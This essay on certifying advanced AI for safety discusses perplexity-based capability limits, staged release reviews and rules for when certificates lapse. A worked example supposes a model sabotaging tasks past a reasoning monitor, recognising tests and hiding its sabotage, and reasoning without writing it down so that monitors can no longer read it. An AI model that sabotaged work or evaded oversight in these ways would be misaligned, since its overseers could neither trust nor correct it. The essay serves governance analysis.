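A test of one AI model still applies to that model after a stronger one comes out, but it is weak evidence about the stronger one. The panel could certify a single named system, a method of building systems, or every system up to a stated level of capability, and how quickly the certificate goes out of date depends on which it certifies. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for consensus that development "will be done safely", which comes closest to certifying a method.

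### Three things a panel could certify

A certificate for a named system would cover one trained model together with the software, tools and safeguards around it. The panel would rely on tests of that exact system and on records of its behaviour in limited use. The certificate would stop applying if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools, and a new way of attacking the safeguards could undermine it at any time. Otherwise it could stay valid for as long as people used the system. Because a panel can't test a system until somebody has built it, the certificate could govern the release of a superintelligence but not the decision to build one. A superintelligence that kept learning or rewrote its own software would also soon stop being the system the panel had tested.

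A certificate for a method would cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. The panel would want evidence that the method works on several generations of models, and an explanation of why it works, because otherwise nobody could predict when it might stop working. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an early attempt at part of such an explanation. It gives a mathematical account, tested on several training setups, of which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common in a model. Apollo published it on 3 December, so it is too new to have been well replicated. A method certificate could last through several generations, until developers changed the method or built a model so capable that the method failed.

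The broadest certificate would cover every system below a capability limit, regardless of who built it or how. The panel would need evidence that no such system could cause a catastrophe, or that existing safeguards would stop any attempt. A single system below the limit with an unexpected dangerous ability would undermine the certificate, so it would remain valid only while the capability measure indicated how dangerous systems were.

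### Reviews at each stage of release

AI companies already review named systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff and public release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. When staff start using the model, the emphasis moves to testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour. At public release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse.

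Releasing a system in stages is like issuing a series of certificates for it, each covering more people and more uses. The narrow stages can reveal problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A certificate based on the old tests would already have been wrong when it was issued.

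Reviews inside a company can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But the committee is part of OpenAI, and a government would want someone outside the company to make the final decision.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

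Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that reviews before deployment miss dangers that arise earlier. Thieves could steal a model, or the methods behind it, even if the company had decided not to release the model. A certificate for a named system would therefore have to cover the developer's security as well as the model's behaviour.

### Findings that last and findings that do not

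Any of these certificates would rely on findings that go out of date at very different rates. Test scores go out of date quickly, as those on GPQA Diamond did. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

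Success rates for safeguards also go out of date quickly, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Even on the day of the test, these rates can be misleading because they depend on how many attempts attackers get. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the skilled attackers who succeeded about half the time with ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time with 100.

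Safety standards can become obsolete too. OpenAI wrote most of its original policy on dangerous capabilities in December 2023. By August 2026 it considered that policy obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That gap of 32 months is about how long the IPCC took to produce its special report on 1.5°C.

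A proof does not go out of date in this way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats predicting data and compressing it as equivalent, and cites a theorem that Claude Shannon proved in 1948. The theorem will apply to a superintelligence just as it applied to GPT-3.5, but it does not show that a good predictor is safe.

Well-replicated mechanisms can also last for years. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers add data and computing power, a pattern they call a scaling law. The pattern has held up better than the policies based on it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments' rules largely assumed developers would make AI more capable by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to reasoning models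 instead.

### The proposal for evolving limits

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something close to a series of certificates, each covering systems up to a capability limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

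The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be too harsh if an outside body set the limits and could refuse to raise them, but the proposal does not provide for one.

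Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward eight days earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The average error, which researchers call the loss or log-perplexity, is:

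L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of two means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

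Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

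One is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it excludes anything a model gains from that training. The figures below are Kaplan's, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives each model's score on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
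| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This mismatch between loss and capability can also last for years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A certificate for systems with perplexity no lower than roughly GPT-4's would have covered most of OpenAI's progress between those releases.

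Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure. To stay within a limit, a company would have to make a capable model look like a poor predictor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately crude example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

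Companies' scores can also differ for innocent reasons. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 1/16. The loss is 2.8 if the word is one token, but it averages 1.4 per token if the word is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, even though the prediction is equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

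A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly once the limit rose. A panel would have few intermediate systems to study before a large jump in capability. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and later versions of the limit could close the gaps.

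Pachocki accepts that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, so he and Kaplan disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan wants to track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A certificate could set a limit on each. The limit on evasion would probably matter most, because a model that can evade monitoring makes the panel's other evidence less reliable.

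### Rules for lapse

The simplest way to end a certificate is to give it a fixed term. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by California and the EU, has a formal review at least every 12 months. It also requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a fixed term alone could be too long if progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. At the new rate, a 12-month term would cover as much progress as almost 23 months at the old one.

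A certificate could instead lapse when a system crossed a capability threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking, so it needed stronger safeguards.

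Thresholds work only if somebody notices when a system crosses them. Anthropic reassesses risk in periodic reports, but METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A certificate should therefore lapse when a system has plausibly crossed a threshold, even without proof.

The most direct trigger for a method certificate to lapse is a change of training method. Such changes can happen quickly. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, followed by a massive shift in training within about a year. But developers adjust their methods constantly, and most adjustments do not affect safety. So the panel could list the features its conclusion depended on, such as what the developer rewards and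 whether people can read the model's reasoning, and the certificate would lapse if any of them changed. To enforce this, inspectors would need access to the company's training methods.

A serious incident is the clearest reason to withdraw a certificate, but by then something has already gone wrong, and with superintelligence the first serious incident might be irreversible. Withdrawing certificates after incidents also gives companies a reason to hide problems. Near misses could trigger a review without automatically ending the certificate, so companies would have less to lose by reporting them.

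Letting a certificate lapse also does little good if people cannot stop the systems it covered. Withdrawing approval from a method prevents developers from building the next system but leaves existing ones running. OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Governments would need a similar ability to stop every certified system, including copies running in other countries.

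### A certificate issued in January

Suppose that, under these rules, a panel certifies a method for one year in January. Developers train a model by reinforcement learning, and a second model, the monitor, reads its written reasoning and flags signs of sabotage. The panel has tested the method on three models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before. Out of 1,000 planted acts of sabotage in each test, the monitor missed 10 with the smallest model, 15 with the middle one and 20 with the largest.

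In June a developer uses the same method with ten times as much computing power again. If the trend continues, the monitor should miss about 25 acts of sabotage. If it misses close to that number, the panel would have some reason to extend the certificate to the new model. If it misses 80, the method would be failing faster than expected. If it misses none, the panel should also be suspicious, because the model might have recognised the test and made its sabotage easy to catch.

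In September, another developer introduces a technique that lets a model do most of its reasoning without writing it down. The new model is no larger than the January models and scores no higher on capability tests, but the monitor has almost nothing to read. Only eight months after the panel issued the certificate, the evidence behind it no longer applies.

| Rule for lapse | Larger model in June | New technique in September |
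|---|---|---|
| One-year term | Remains valid | Remains valid |
| Capability threshold | Lapses if the model crosses it | Remains valid |
| Change of training method | Remains valid | Lapses |
| Serious incident | Remains valid until one occurs | Remains valid until one occurs |

A perplexity limit would also miss the September model if the new technique left pretraining unchanged. A method certificate would therefore need both a capability threshold and a rule on training methods, and it would need to expire after a fixed term in case nobody noticed a change. Publishing assessments more often would help only if the panel learned about the new technique.

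### Evidence from weaker systems

The panel in the example could test the June model before extending the certificate, but it would have to decide whether to certify a superintelligence before anyone had built one, using evidence from weaker systems.

That evidence may become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to recognise tests more often. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rests mainly on their limited capability, which would not apply to a superintelligence. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover also expects commercial pressure to turn safety cases into a stamp of approval for companies that continue dangerous work. Kaplan, whose company is building such models, acknowledges that there is no solid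 science of alignment yet.

Some evidence could carry over to systems the panel had not tested. A proof applies to any system that meets its assumptions, and researchers might find a mechanism that keeps AI under control regardless of how capable it is. Neither exists yet for superintelligence. Without one, the panel would be assuming that a trend among weaker systems continues far beyond the range it had tested.

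Altman and Brockman's approach would shorten each extrapolation by raising the limit in steps. Evidence from one level would support a certificate for systems slightly above it, and developers would then test those systems before the next increase. But mistakes could accumulate. If each of ten decisions had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 90%. Later tests might reveal an earlier mistake, but a model that had learned to hide its behaviour could pass all of them.

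Going in steps also requires stopping in time. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. Limits would have to stop development well below the level at which the panel expected its safeguards to fail.

Evidence from weaker systems can be a good reason to refuse a certificate, since a safeguard that fails against them is unlikely to hold against a superintelligence. It might also justify a small increase in a capability limit, but it does not currently justify certifying a superintelligent system or a method for building one. If governments raised the limit in small steps, the panel could approve one modest increase after another until an approved system was a superintelligence, without ever having to answer the Statement's question directly.
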